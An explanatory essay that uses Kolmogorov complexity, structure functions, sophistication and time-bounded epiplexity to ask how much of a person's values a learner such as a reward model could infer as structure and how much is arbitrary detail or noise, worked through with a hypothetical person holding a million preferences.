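# How much of human values is learnable structure and how much is arbitrary detail

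## What does it mean for part of someone's values to be arbitrary?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want, from examples of their choices or by asking them questions, so that nobody has to write the goals out in advance. Daniel Dewey suggested the idea in 2011 in "Learning What to Value", according to LessWrong's *value learning*. The usual reason for wanting it, given in *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of a paper by Nate Soares, is that a machine does what its program specifies, and the specification may fit its makers' intentions poorly.

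How hard it is to learn a person's values depends on how much structure those values have. If nearly everything a person wants follows from a few principles, a learner that finds those principles can work out the rest, but if the wants are unrelated, it has to learn them one at a time. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that our values have a rational structure that makes them predictable. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues instead that value consists of a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates. The disagreement is hard to settle without a unit for measuring "nearly everything" and "a large number", which the mathematics of description length provides.

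### Preferences and the machines that learn them

A preference is a comparison made from a particular agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives its form as "Agent A prefers X to Y", unlike the claim that X is better than Y from no particular point of view. A pairwise comparison records which of two options a person picked when offered both. In the wide sense that value learning needs, a person's values are all of their stable preferences, moral and trivial alike.

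A utility function assigns numbers to options so that $u(X) > u(Y)$ exactly when the person prefers X to Y. It can exist only if the person can rank any two options and the rankings never run in a circle. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, a reward function similarly scores each outcome, and the program learns to collect a high total. Utility and reward differ when something is good only for what it leads to. De Font-Reaulx's example is a flu vaccination, which someone may rank highly without finding it rewarding.

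In practice the learner is often a language model. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word. A reward model usually starts from such a network and replaces its output with a single number, a score for how much people will like a given reply. Developers most often fit that score, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

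$$P(i > j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training on many pairwise comparisons pushes the scores of chosen replies above those of rejected ones.

### Measuring a description in bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints the object and then stops. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) gives two examples. The string 010101010101010101 can be described as "nine repetitions of 01", and the description would be barely longer for a million repetitions. The string 011001011010110101 has the same length, but there may be no description of it much shorter than the string itself.

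Mathematicians call a patternless string incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the string can print it. Most strings are incompressible, and *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) proves this by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So the fraction of strings that a program can shorten by more than $k$ bits is below $2^{-k}$. For a record of 10,000 coin tosses, the chance that any program saves more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

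The length of the shortest program for a string depends on the programming language, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the shortest Java program for some string is 5,000 bits long. A LISP programmer can write a translator that runs Java programs inside LISP, then append those 5,000 bits. The shortest LISP program is therefore longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every string. The same argument works in the other direction. By the invariance theorem, the lengths of a string's shortest programs in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages and not on the string.

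For a very long object the constant hardly matters. For a small one it can be larger than the thing one is trying to measure. Kolmogorov, in a remark that *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reproduces, expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. That is reassuring for a list of a million preferences and no help with a rule that takes 200 bits to state. At the extreme, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) notes, one can always rig up a machine on which a chosen string has minimal complexity, simply by building the string into the machine. Anyone who wants the figure to mean something has to fix the language before looking at the object. (There is also no general procedure for computing the exact figure. Ordinary compression software gives an upper bound.)

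What the learner already knows matters too. The conditional complexity of $x$ given $y$, written $K(x \mid y)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this to language models by estimating how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a trained model's weights without counting them toward its length. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, and on some of them 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance. Without the model, the shortest program would presumably be enormous.

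A preference is also arbitrary only relative to a learner, because it is arbitrary if the learner could not predict it from anything else they know. The same preference can therefore be arbitrary to one learner and obvious to another. A stranger's wish for Liverpool to win seems arbitrary until you learn that they grew up near the club's stadium. An arbitrary preference can still be important and justified. For example, the choice of whom to marry matters a great deal to most people, but is very hard to predict from general principles.

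### Structure, detail and noise

De Font-Reaulx does not know Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is highly confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. This is structure that people share. The inference runs through other things the cousin presumably cares about, such as health and an unpunctured skin, and de Font-Reaulx writes the general pattern as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \mathrm{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

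Here $V(o)$ is how much the person values an outcome $o$, $r(o)$ is how much they value it for its own sake, and each Impact term is how much $o$ changes the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$. The pattern covers an unlimited number of cases, including catastrophes that nobody has lived through. But because the formula takes $r(o)$ as given, it explains how people derive many wants from a smaller set of basic ones without settling how large or orderly that set is.

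Some wants are hard to derive even though nearly everyone has them. Most people wince at fingernails on a blackboard, but a learner who knew only that people dislike pain, injury and loud noise probably wouldn't guess this. The dislike is an arbitrary detail that people share. Arbital's entry makes a similar claim about broader values. It uses the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and argues that the items do not reduce to one another. Whether or not that is right, a learner needs to record a shared detail only once for the whole population. A pretrained language model's training data probably already includes many mentions of the blackboard example.

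Other detail belongs to one person. Someone might always choose a blue mug over an otherwise identical green one, and still do so next year. A learner can't infer this preference from other people, so it has to learn it from the mug's owner. Some large differences between people contain little detail of this kind. A vegetarian and a meat-eater may disagree about thousands of menus, but once a learner knows the shared facts about food, a single bit, whether the person eats meat, accounts for most of the disagreement.

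Noise is variation in a person's answers that doesn't repeat when they are asked again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If an experimenter makes a drinker choose between 500 grains and 501, the drinker will pick one, and may well pick the other tomorrow. The choice doesn't reflect a preference, so a learner that fails to predict it hasn't missed anything about the drinker's values.

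Arbitrary detail in people's values and random noise can look the same in a table of pairwise comparisons. Suppose 1,000 people each choose once between tea and coffee, and the result is 500 to 500. Half of them may be devoted tea drinkers, or nobody may care and everyone may have answered at random. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled answers gives tea and coffee equal scores in both cases. This is one example of why *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that pooling many people's comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats disagreement between two reasonable annotators as normal, so disagreement alone does not prove error.

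Researchers have to ask the same people again to distinguish those who prefer tea from those who are indifferent. But preferences drift, as Lambert points out, so a different answer after a year may reflect a change of mind rather than indifference. Asking again sooner makes drift less likely, but people may then repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

### A person with a million preferences

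Suppose a person has 1,000,000 yes/no preferences. A rule settles 990,000 of them and takes 200 bits to state, including the part that says which cases it leaves open. Independent coin flips settled the other 10,000, one flip for each, and the person has kept to the results ever since.

Writing out all the answers one by one would take 1,000,000 bits. Stating the rule and then listing the 10,000 open answers in order (a two-part code) takes about 10,200 bits. By the counting argument, the 10,000 bits of coin flips will almost certainly not shrink noticeably, whichever language is fixed beforehand. The 200 bits for the rule depend more on the language, and a different one might need 50 bits or 500.

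Measured by description length, nearly all of this person's values are arbitrary, because 10,000 of the 10,200 bits, or about 98%, are detail. But a learner who knows only the rule and guesses in the open cases would get all 990,000 governed cases right and about half of the 10,000 open ones. It would make about 5,000 mistakes in a million cases, an error rate of 0.5%. The same values can therefore be called almost entirely arbitrary if we measure the share of the description, or almost entirely predictable if we measure the share of the choices, and we can infer very little about one share from the other.

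The gap arises because a rule can be stated briefly however many cases it covers, while each coin flip takes a full bit to record and covers only one case. The gap can change even if the error rate doesn't. Suppose the rule gave an answer in all million cases and was wrong in 5,000 of them, scattered without any pattern. A learner who applied it would still err 0.5% of the time, but a full description would now have to specify where the 5,000 exceptions are. There are roughly $2^{45{,}400}$ ways to pick 5,000 places out of a million, so this takes about 45,400 bits, more than four times the 10,000 bits of detail in the original example.

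Whether the detail is shared or personal affects the length of the description even more. If 1,000 people follow the same rule but each settles the open cases with their own coin flips, the complete record is about 10 million bits, nearly all of it personal. If the coin were flipped only once per case for all of humanity, describing the same 1,000 people would take 10,200 bits, and a learner could get the open answers from any one of them. If each person flipped again every time they were asked, the answers to the open cases would be pure noise, with no values in them to record, and the 200-bit rule would be the whole description.

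The 0.5% also depends on counting every case equally, though some of the million choices come up more often than others. If half of the questions people actually face are among the 10,000 open cases, the learner who knows only the rule will be wrong roughly a quarter of the time. Neither measure accounts for stakes. The 5,000 wrong guesses might all concern mugs, or they might include whether the person would want life support.

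## How can structure be separated from detail mathematically?

The example of the person with a million preferences started from a known rule and a known set of open cases. A learner has only the million answers and must work out from them which part is rule and which is detail. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to define that split in the early 1970s, and his proposal grew into the field now called algorithmic statistics.

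Kolmogorov published almost nothing about the idea. Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023), in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?*, piece together its history from a 1973 photograph of him at a blackboard in Tallinn, an abstract of a few lines for a 1974 talk in Moscow, and notes from a seminar he opened in 1981. The information theorist Thomas Cover, who gave the idea some of its present vocabulary, remembered spending many hours trying to understand its motivation.

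### Describing a list in two parts

Write the object as a string $x$ of zeros and ones. For a person's preferences, $x$ is the list of yes/no answers in a fixed order. Kolmogorov's two-part code first describes a finite set $S$ of strings that contains $x$, and then gives the position of $x$ when the members of $S$ stand in alphabetical order. The set is the model. If it has $|S|$ members, the position takes $\log|S|$ bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). With $K(S)$ for the length of the shortest program that prints every member of $S$ and halts, the two parts together can't be appreciably shorter than the best description of $x$:

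$$K(x) \le K(S) + \log|S| + O(1)$$

The term $O(1)$ stands for a constant that is the same for every $x$ and $S$. It covers the length of the short program that puts the two parts back together.

Semenov and colleagues illustrate this with a million tosses of a coin that lands heads twice as often as tails. A good model of the resulting sequence $x$ is the set of all sequences with the same number of heads. Stating that number takes about 20 bits and stating the position of $x$ in the set takes about 918,000, and this total is almost always close to the shortest possible. The set of all million-toss sequences takes fewer bits to describe, but stating the position then takes the full 1,000,000 bits because the model ignores the bias. The set that contains only $x$ needs no position, and its total is as short as any, but it overfits because it includes every accident of the tossing in the model.

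Statisticians independently developed similar ideas. Wallace and Boulton described a version in 1968. Rissanen's minimum description length principle, published in 1978, is to choose the model that minimizes the combined length of the model's description and the data's description using that model.

### The structure function

Kolmogorov's next step was to limit the model to $k$ bits and ask how small a set containing $x$ one can describe within that limit. The answer, as a function of $k$, is the structure function:

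$$h_x(k) = \min\{\log|S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le k\}$$

It gives the number of bits of detail that remain once the model may use $k$ bits.

For the person with a million preferences, the curve plots the remaining detail against $k$. When the model specifies only that there are a million answers, $k$ is near zero and the curve is at about 1,000,000. By $k = 200$ the model has room for the rule. The set then contains every list that obeys the rule, whatever its answers to the open cases. There are $2^{10{,}000}$ such lists, so the curve has dropped to about 10,000. After that, each extra bit in the model removes one bit of detail, for example by recording the answer to one open case, which halves the set. At about 10,200 bits only one list is left and the curve reaches zero.

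| Model | Bits in the model | Bits of detail left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lists of a million answers | close to 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Lists that obey the rule | 200 | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| The same, with 4,000 open answers filled in | 4,200 | 6,000 | 10,200 |
| This person's list alone | 10,200 | 0 | 10,200 |

Bits can always be moved from the position to the model one for one. Vereshchagin and Shen explain in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) that one can cut any set into $2^s$ equal parts and name the part that contains $x$, which adds about $s$ bits to the model and takes $s$ bits off the position. The reverse trade, from a small, complicated set to a larger, simpler one with the same total, isn't always possible. This is why the row with 200 model bits is more informative than the two below it, even though all three have the same total.

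Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, call a set $S$ optimal for $x$ when $K(S) + \log|S|$ equals $K(x)$ to within a constant. The shortest program for an optimal set is a sufficient statistic, a term R. A. Fisher introduced for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. The shortest sufficient statistic is called the minimal sufficient statistic. On the graph, it is at the point where the curve first meets the diagonal line $k + h = K(x)$, and in the table it is the rule.

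Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, call the bits that remain at that point noise, and meaningless. That suits their example of sending a picture of rain over a slow connection, where the sender can transmit the fact that it is raining and let the receiver place the drops at random. It doesn't suit stable preferences, where the leftover bits are arbitrary detail and a learner that filled them in at random would often go against what the person wants. (If the list comes from a single round of questions, some real noise will be mixed in with them.)

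### How well a model fits

The randomness deficiency of $x$ in $S$ measures how much regularity a model misses:

$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log|S| - K(x \mid S)$$

Given a set, most of its members can't be described in many fewer bits than it takes to specify their position in it. These members are typical of the set, and their deficiency is close to zero. A large deficiency means that $x$ has a pattern that most members lack. Among all lists of a million answers, the rule-follower's list has a deficiency of about 1,000,000 − 10,200 = 989,800 bits. Among the lists that obey the rule, its deficiency is about zero, because coin flips decided the cases the rule left open and so added no further pattern.

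A low deficiency isn't enough to make a model good. Take all the lists that obey the rule except one, which belongs to a stranger who follows the same rule but settled the open cases with different coin flips. Our person is as typical of this set as of the full one. But to describe it one has to spell out the stranger's 10,000 answers, and the total rises to about 20,200 bits. (Vereshchagin and Shen make the same point with random strings.)

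Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that looking for the shortest total takes care of fit as well. The lowest deficiency that any model of at most $k$ bits can reach, which they write $\beta_x(k)$, is the height of the curve above the diagonal:

$$\beta_x(k) = h_x(k) + k - K(x)$$

This matters because no algorithm can compute the deficiency, or even approach it steadily from above or below. If two researchers describe the same person differently, neither can prove that their model leaves nothing unexplained, but anyone can check which description is shorter.

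The equation holds up to terms of order $\log n$ for a string of $n$ bits, in both $k$ and the value of the function. For a million answers $\log n$ is about 20, but the proof multiplies it by an unspecified constant. The resulting error hardly affects the 10,000 bits of detail, though it could be as large as a 200-bit rule. Gács and colleagues keep their error terms to additive constants wherever they can, because in very regular data the logarithmic terms may be larger than everything else.

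The structure function also measures how well a program of limited size can predict the answers. Suppose the program goes through the list in order, using the earlier answers to assign probabilities to the next one. If it gave the actual answer probability $p$, its loss is $-\log p$ bits, which is zero if it was certain of that answer and one bit if it gave even odds. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that the smallest total loss for any predictor of at most $k$ bits is $h_x(k)$, again up to logarithmic terms. For the rule-follower, a 200-bit predictor loses one bit on each of the 10,000 open cases and nothing on the other 990,000.

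### High complexity with little structure

In 1988 the computer scientist Moshe Koppel defined the amount of structure in a string slightly differently and called it sophistication. He described a string $x$ by a program $P$ that halts on every input, together with its input data $D$. The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the shortest $P$ among all such pairs whose combined length is within $c$ bits of the shortest possible. Vitányi later showed in *Meaningful Information* that this agrees with the length of the minimal sufficient statistic.

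Koppel wanted to separate sophistication from total complexity, because a random object is "maximally complex but completely lacking in structure". Suppose someone settled each of a million yes-or-no preferences by a separate coin flip. Their list of preferences has a complexity of about 1,000,000 bits, a hundred times the rule-follower's, but its sophistication is close to zero, because the best model is the set of all possible lists. The list of someone who answers yes to every question also has a sophistication close to zero, but its complexity is perhaps a few dozen bits. So if we learned that human values take a vast number of bits to describe, we still wouldn't know whether a learner faces an intricate system or a long list of unrelated facts.

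The choice of $c$ can greatly change the measured amount of structure. Suppose the shortest description of some list uses a 3,000-bit model, while the best description with a 200-bit model is ten bits longer. With $c = 5$ the list has 3,000 bits of structure, and with $c = 20$ it has 200. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) discusses this instability in detail. One remedy is a variant called coarse sophistication, which counts the slack $c$ as a penalty instead of fixing it beforehand.

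This division between structure and detail works only if programs are required to halt. Gács and colleagues show that if a program may keep listing members of $S$ without ever indicating that the list is complete, the simplest optimal model for any string of complexity $k$ is the set of all strings of complexity at most $k$. The model then captures only a string's complexity, so the opening digits of pi have the same model as a short random string of the same complexity.

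Even with that requirement, the theory counts less as structure than one might expect. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if a string has a simple model that fits it, and a simple procedure that always halts turns it into another string, then the new string has such a model too. An ethical code might be 50,000 bits long and picked at random from all the codes of that length in some simple rule language where every code answers every question. The code is typical of such codes, so the full set of answers it generates is typical of the sets they generate, and the collection of those sets is easy to describe. The code's 50,000 bits only specify which member of the collection it generates, so they count as detail, and the model contains only the rule language. The same argument could reclassify much of the rule-follower's 200 bits as detail.

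To keep the rule as part of the structure, one has to decide beforehand which sets may serve as models, for instance only those that consist of one rule with its open cases left free. Gács and colleagues considered their results so general that further work "must be aimed at restrictions on this model class".

### Strings with no clean division

Some strings are neither highly patterned, nor random, nor a simple mixture of the two, though *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) notes that these examples make it tempting to guess otherwise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that for any curve that starts no higher than $n$, reaches zero when $k$ equals the string's complexity, and loses at least one bit of detail for each bit of model on the way down, some string of about $n$ bits has a structure function that follows it. The match is exact up to terms logarithmic in $n$, plus the number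 of bits needed to describe the curve.

The proof is a counting argument. For each $k$, we list all the sets that are simple enough and small enough to lie below the chosen curve, and cross out their members. There are roughly $2^k$ such sets with at most $2^{h(k)}$ members each, so this removes at most about $2^{k+h(k)}$ strings. Because $k + h(k)$ is never more than $n$, a small adjustment ensures that at least one string of $n$ bits remains. The first remaining string has no model below the curve, and a further argument shows that it has models close to the curve.

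One possible curve falls by one bit of detail for each bit added to the model until near the end, then drops to zero. Strings with this curve are non-stochastic. In his 1981 seminar, Kolmogorov called a string $(\alpha, \beta)$-stochastic if some model of at most $\alpha$ bits leaves a deficiency of at most $\beta$. A string is non-stochastic if no such model exists for any reasonably small $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Gács and colleagues gave a sharp result, using a slightly adjusted deficiency and treating $n$ as known. For every $k$ below $n$, there is a string of $n$ bits, with complexity at most $k$, for which every model simpler than $k - c_1$ leaves a deficiency above $n - k - c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants, so the bounds have no logarithmic terms.

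For $n$ = 1,000,000 and $k$ = 10,200, there is a list of a million answers that is about as complex as the rule-follower's but much harder to model. A 200-bit model is almost useless, and a 10,000-bit model is hardly better, since it leaves about 990,000 bits of detail. A predictor of that size would lose about 0.99 bits per answer, against one bit for guessing. Yet the answers are closely related. Vereshchagin and Shen call strings at this extreme antistochastic and report that any $K(x)$ bits of such a string $x$, together with a hint of logarithmic length, determine the rest. Any 10,200 of the answers, with such a hint, would therefore determine the other 989,800. For the rule-follower, 10,200 answers chosen at random would include only about 100 of the open cases and leave some 9,900 unknown.

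Human values could also be like this, rather than a short rule that covers nearly everything or a long list of quirks. Someone's preferences could be completely coherent and still not divide into structure that a learner could extract and detail it could set aside. Vitányi describes the information in such strings as all meaningful, with almost nothing accidental, so the simplest explanation of each string is the string itself. A learner that had worked out half of that explanation would have gained almost nothing.

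Probably nobody's values are non-stochastic in the strict sense. Vereshchagin and Shen show that a randomised program produces a string that isn't $(\alpha, \alpha)$-stochastic with probability at most about $2^{-\alpha}$, up to a factor that grows as a power of $n$. The bound also has a factor that depends on the program, so it is weak for a process that takes many more than $\alpha$ bits to describe, as evolution followed by an upbringing may. Vereshchagin and Vitányi think non-stochastic data could be common when a complex process generates a small sample. But Leonid Levin, who had proved an early version of the result on shapes, never published it because he did not believe that such strings "could exist in the world". They would have to contain a lot of information about which programs eventually halt, which no algorithm can determine in general.

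Running time gives a more concrete reason for doubt. Semenov and colleagues describe a theorem that the structure function, in suitable coordinates, is the same curve as the one showing how the shortest program for a string shrinks as the program is allowed more time to run. A non-stochastic string has a short program, but that program takes an astronomically long time to run. No brain could compute the million answers from 10,200 bits in a lifetime, so a brain would have to store them more or less one by one and have arrived at this particular list by chance.

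A weaker form of the problem is common, though, when the models come from a restricted family. Gács and colleagues consider the alternating string 1010…10 and restrict the models to sets of all strings with a given length and number of ones. For a million digits, the only set containing the string leaves about 999,990 bits of detail, even though a tiny program can print the string given its length, so the family contains no sufficient statistic for it. Any practical value learner also uses a restricted family of models, so it may find no clean division between structure and detail in someone's values even when a simple one exists outside the family.

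## Does the separation hold for real data and limited computers?

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that models must be restricted to a chosen family even when computing power is unlimited. If any finite set may serve as a model, then almost everything in the physical world has a minimal sufficient statistic of almost no length, and that would include anyone's list of preferences.

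### A model that fits nearly everything

Epstein's argument uses the halting sequence, an infinite string of zeros and ones that records, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No algorithm can compute this sequence. Writing $\mathcal{H}$ for it, Epstein defines its information about a string $x$ as

$$I(x;\mathcal{H}) = K(x) - K(x \mid \mathcal{H})$$

This is the number of bits that a program for $x$ could save by looking up which programs halt. The saving is negligible for almost all strings.

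Gács and colleagues construct a model for $x$ as follows. Let $k$ be the complexity of $x$. A program runs all programs of up to $k$ bits side by side and lists every string they print, in the order they appear. Let $N$ be the length of the complete list and $i$ the position of $x$ on it. Write both numbers in binary, and let $m$ be the run of digits they share before they first differ, where $i$ has a 0 and $N$ has a 1. The model for $x$ is the set of strings whose positions begin with $m$ and then a 0. A program given $k$ and $m$ can print this set and halt, because it only needs to reach position $m1000\ldots$, and the complete list is at least that long.

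Describing this model takes about as many bits as $m$ has digits, plus a few to state $k$. Each digit of $m$ also shortens the remaining detail by about one bit, so the two-part code is close to the shortest possible. And $m$ is nearly always short, because only about one string in $2^j$ shares $j$ digits with $N$. Anyone with access to the halting sequence could compute $N$ and describe such a string in about $j$ fewer bits, so the length of $m$ is at most $I(x;\mathcal{H})$, up to small terms.

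For the person with a million preferences, $k$ is about 10,200. Unless their list has some unusual relation to the halting problem, a model of a few dozen bits, plus the fixed program that does the listing, is sufficient. This model specifies little more than the list's complexity, so the 200-bit rule counts as detail. The structure function described earlier for this person, with its drop at 200 bits, is therefore correct only if models must be rules about preferences. Requiring programs to halt excludes the set of all strings of complexity at most $k$, but a slice of that set is still allowed and works almost as well.

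### Could preferences be an exception?

Epstein argues that real data contain little halting information, relying on the Independence Postulate, which Levin sets out in *Forbidden Information*. Suppose an $n$-bit mathematical statement defines a sequence $X$, and $k$ bits of instructions are enough to find a sequence $Y$ in the physical world. The postulate is that $X$ and $Y$ share fewer than $k + n + c$ bits of information, where $c$ is a small constant. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) applies this to Omega, a number with a short definition whose first $m$ digits reveal which programs of up to about $m$ bits halt. Finding any physical copy of those digits would take nearly $m$ bits of instructions, about as many as writing the digits out.

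The halting sequence has a short definition, and a person's answers to a questionnaire can be located with a short description. Picking one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits, and identifying the questionnaire takes perhaps a few hundred more. The answers can then contain at most a few hundred bits of information about the halting problem, which also limits how much structure the unrestricted theory can assign to them.

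A 200-bit rule would fit under that limit, but what counts as structure here would mostly concern which programs halt, rather than food or friendship. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that wherever a larger model makes the total description suddenly shorter, the best model of that size is interchangeable, up to logarithmic terms, with the number of strings up to a given complexity, which has nothing to do with the subject of the data. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models*, adds that with more exact counting, some strings have minimal statistics that also contain a substantial amount of other information.

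Levin supports the postulate with conservation laws. A computation can't increase the information a string has about a fixed target by more than the length of the program, and a random process is very unlikely to add much. If evolution and upbringing are processes of this kind, they could put halting information into someone's preferences only if it was there at the start. Levin accepts that nobody can rule out an unexplained natural source of such information, and compares the postulate to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. How rare the exceptions are also depends on definitions. *The universal measure of nonstochastic objects* (2026) considers a universal random process, which favours simple objects. In the paper's "structure-free" setting, this process produces non-stochastic objects extremely often if the models are finite sets, but rarely if they are probability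 distributions.

Epstein concludes that dividing a string into model and noise requires substantial limits on the models and on how they are encoded. The reasoning follows Karl Popper's view that a scientific theory has to rule something out. A family of models that gives a near-optimal two-part code for every string anyone will encounter rules out nothing, so its success with one person's preferences isn't evidence about that person. A Markov chain, which predicts each symbol from the last few, does badly on some sequences that a short program can print, so when it does well, we learn something about the sequence.

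The objection seems correct. It shows that the amount of structure in human values depends on which models we allow as well as on the preferences, but it doesn't show that human values lack structure.

### What nobody can compute or prove

Even those who accept the unrestricted definition can't use it to measure anything. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic to any reasonable precision, even when given the string and its complexity. A program can approach the structure function from above by searching for smaller and smaller sets that contain the string, but there is no general way to tell when it has found the smallest.

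It is also impossible to prove that a particular list of preferences has a great deal of structure. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system of mathematics has a number $L$ above which it can't prove a lower bound on any specific string's complexity, although nearly all strings are more complex than $L$. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, find the first string proved to have complexity above $L$, and print it. For large $L$, that program would be shorter than $L$ bits, contradicting the proof that the string's complexity exceeds $L$. A string's sophistication can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant, so the same limit applies to proving high sophistication. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models store terabytes.

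### Structure for a learner with limited time

Finzi and colleagues limit how long a model can run. This excludes Epstein's near-universal model, because listing the strings of complexity up to 10,200 would require running about $2^{10{,}200}$ programs.

Their definitions apply to a random quantity $X$, such as the answers of a randomly chosen person, rather than to a single string. A permitted program must be able, within a time limit $T$, to give the probability of any possible value of $X$ and to draw a random sample. Let $P^*$ be the permitted program that minimises program length plus expected code length:

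$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The epiplexity of $X$ is the length of this program, $S_T(X) = |P^*|$, and measures the structure that a learner with this budget can extract. The time-bounded entropy is the expected number of bits needed to specify $X$ given the program, $H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log 1/P^*(X)]$, and measures what remains unpredictable to that learner.

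Pseudorandom generators show how far these quantities can differ from Kolmogorov complexity. Such a generator is a short program that stretches a random key of $k$ bits into a much longer string of $n$ bits, which no feasible test can distinguish from coin flips with more than a negligible advantage $\varepsilon$. (Feasible here means polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input.) Given the generator, $k$ bits are enough to describe the whole string. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time learners

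$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon < H_{\text{Poly}} \le n + c \qquad \text{and} \qquad S_{\text{Poly}} \le c + n\varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a constant. To any such learner the string is almost entirely random and has almost no structure. Nobody has proved that these generators exist, though modern cryptography assumes that they do.

The theory guarantees much less about high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a similar assumption, that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as $\log n$. For a million answers, that is about 20 bits times an unknown constant, and the proof doesn't give an example.

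The evidence for larger amounts of epiplexity comes from experiments. In one, language models were trained to predict a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. With rule 15 the model soon predicted perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. With rule 30 it made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity near zero. With rule 54 it kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high, although this rule, like the other two, takes only eight bits to state.

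### Reading structure off a loss curve

A researcher can estimate epiplexity from an ordinary training run. Before the network trains on example $Z_i$, the researcher records how many bits the current network $P_i$ needs to encode it. At the end, they work out how many bits the final network $P_M$ would need for the same examples, and add up the differences:

$$|P^*| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

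This is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Random data produce a flat curve with no such area, and a simple pattern produces only a small area because the loss drops steeply early on. The area is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training. A proper estimate requires repeating the run with different model sizes and amounts of training data, then keeping the combination that gives the shortest total description within the computing budget.

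Finzi and colleagues warn that this method isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run in time. They also use a stricter method called requential coding, which is typically two to ten times slower. A student network learns from examples generated by a teacher network, and the researcher counts the bits needed to send those examples to the student. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, so the absolute numbers are rough. However, the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. With requential coding, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. In all three, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

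### Tastes with hidden causes

Suppose a pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit key had settled the 10,000 open cases for the person with a million preferences, instead of coin flips. The complexity of their list would fall from about 10,200 bits to 456 plus the length of the generator. But a learner without the key would still guess wrong in about half of the open cases and would have to ask about each one. These preferences would still be arbitrary detail to every feasible learner, even though a short program generates them.

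Rule 30 is a simple rule about neighbouring cells rather than a cipher, yet the network could not predict its output after 48 steps. Human tastes don't come from ciphers either, but a taste that develops over many years from a few genes and childhood accidents may be just as hard to predict.

Sometimes a learner can search for the hidden cause. Finzi and colleagues hid $h$ cells of a 32-cell row and trained a network to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. The network approached the best possible predictions, apparently by considering all $2^h$ ways of filling in the hidden cells, but the computation it needed grew exponentially with $h$. Such a search might work for a taste with ten hidden yes/no causes, which have only 1,024 combinations, but it would not work for one with a hundred.

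More computing power therefore tends to turn detail into structure. For ordinary datasets, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise and time-bounded entropy to fall as the computing budget grows, and they prove that the sum of the two can't rise. But in another experiment with rule 54, epiplexity rose with the budget up to a threshold and then dropped abruptly, probably because the network then had enough computing power to simulate the rule step by step. Below the threshold, the network had to learn many separate regularities in the moving patterns the rule produces.

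Something similar could be true of Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake. The whole list might follow from a short description of how humans evolved, but deriving it could take so much computation that the list is still the shortest description anyone can use. Finzi and colleagues similarly say that a simulation of basic physics might reproduce natural data from a far shorter program, but that no physical observer could run it.

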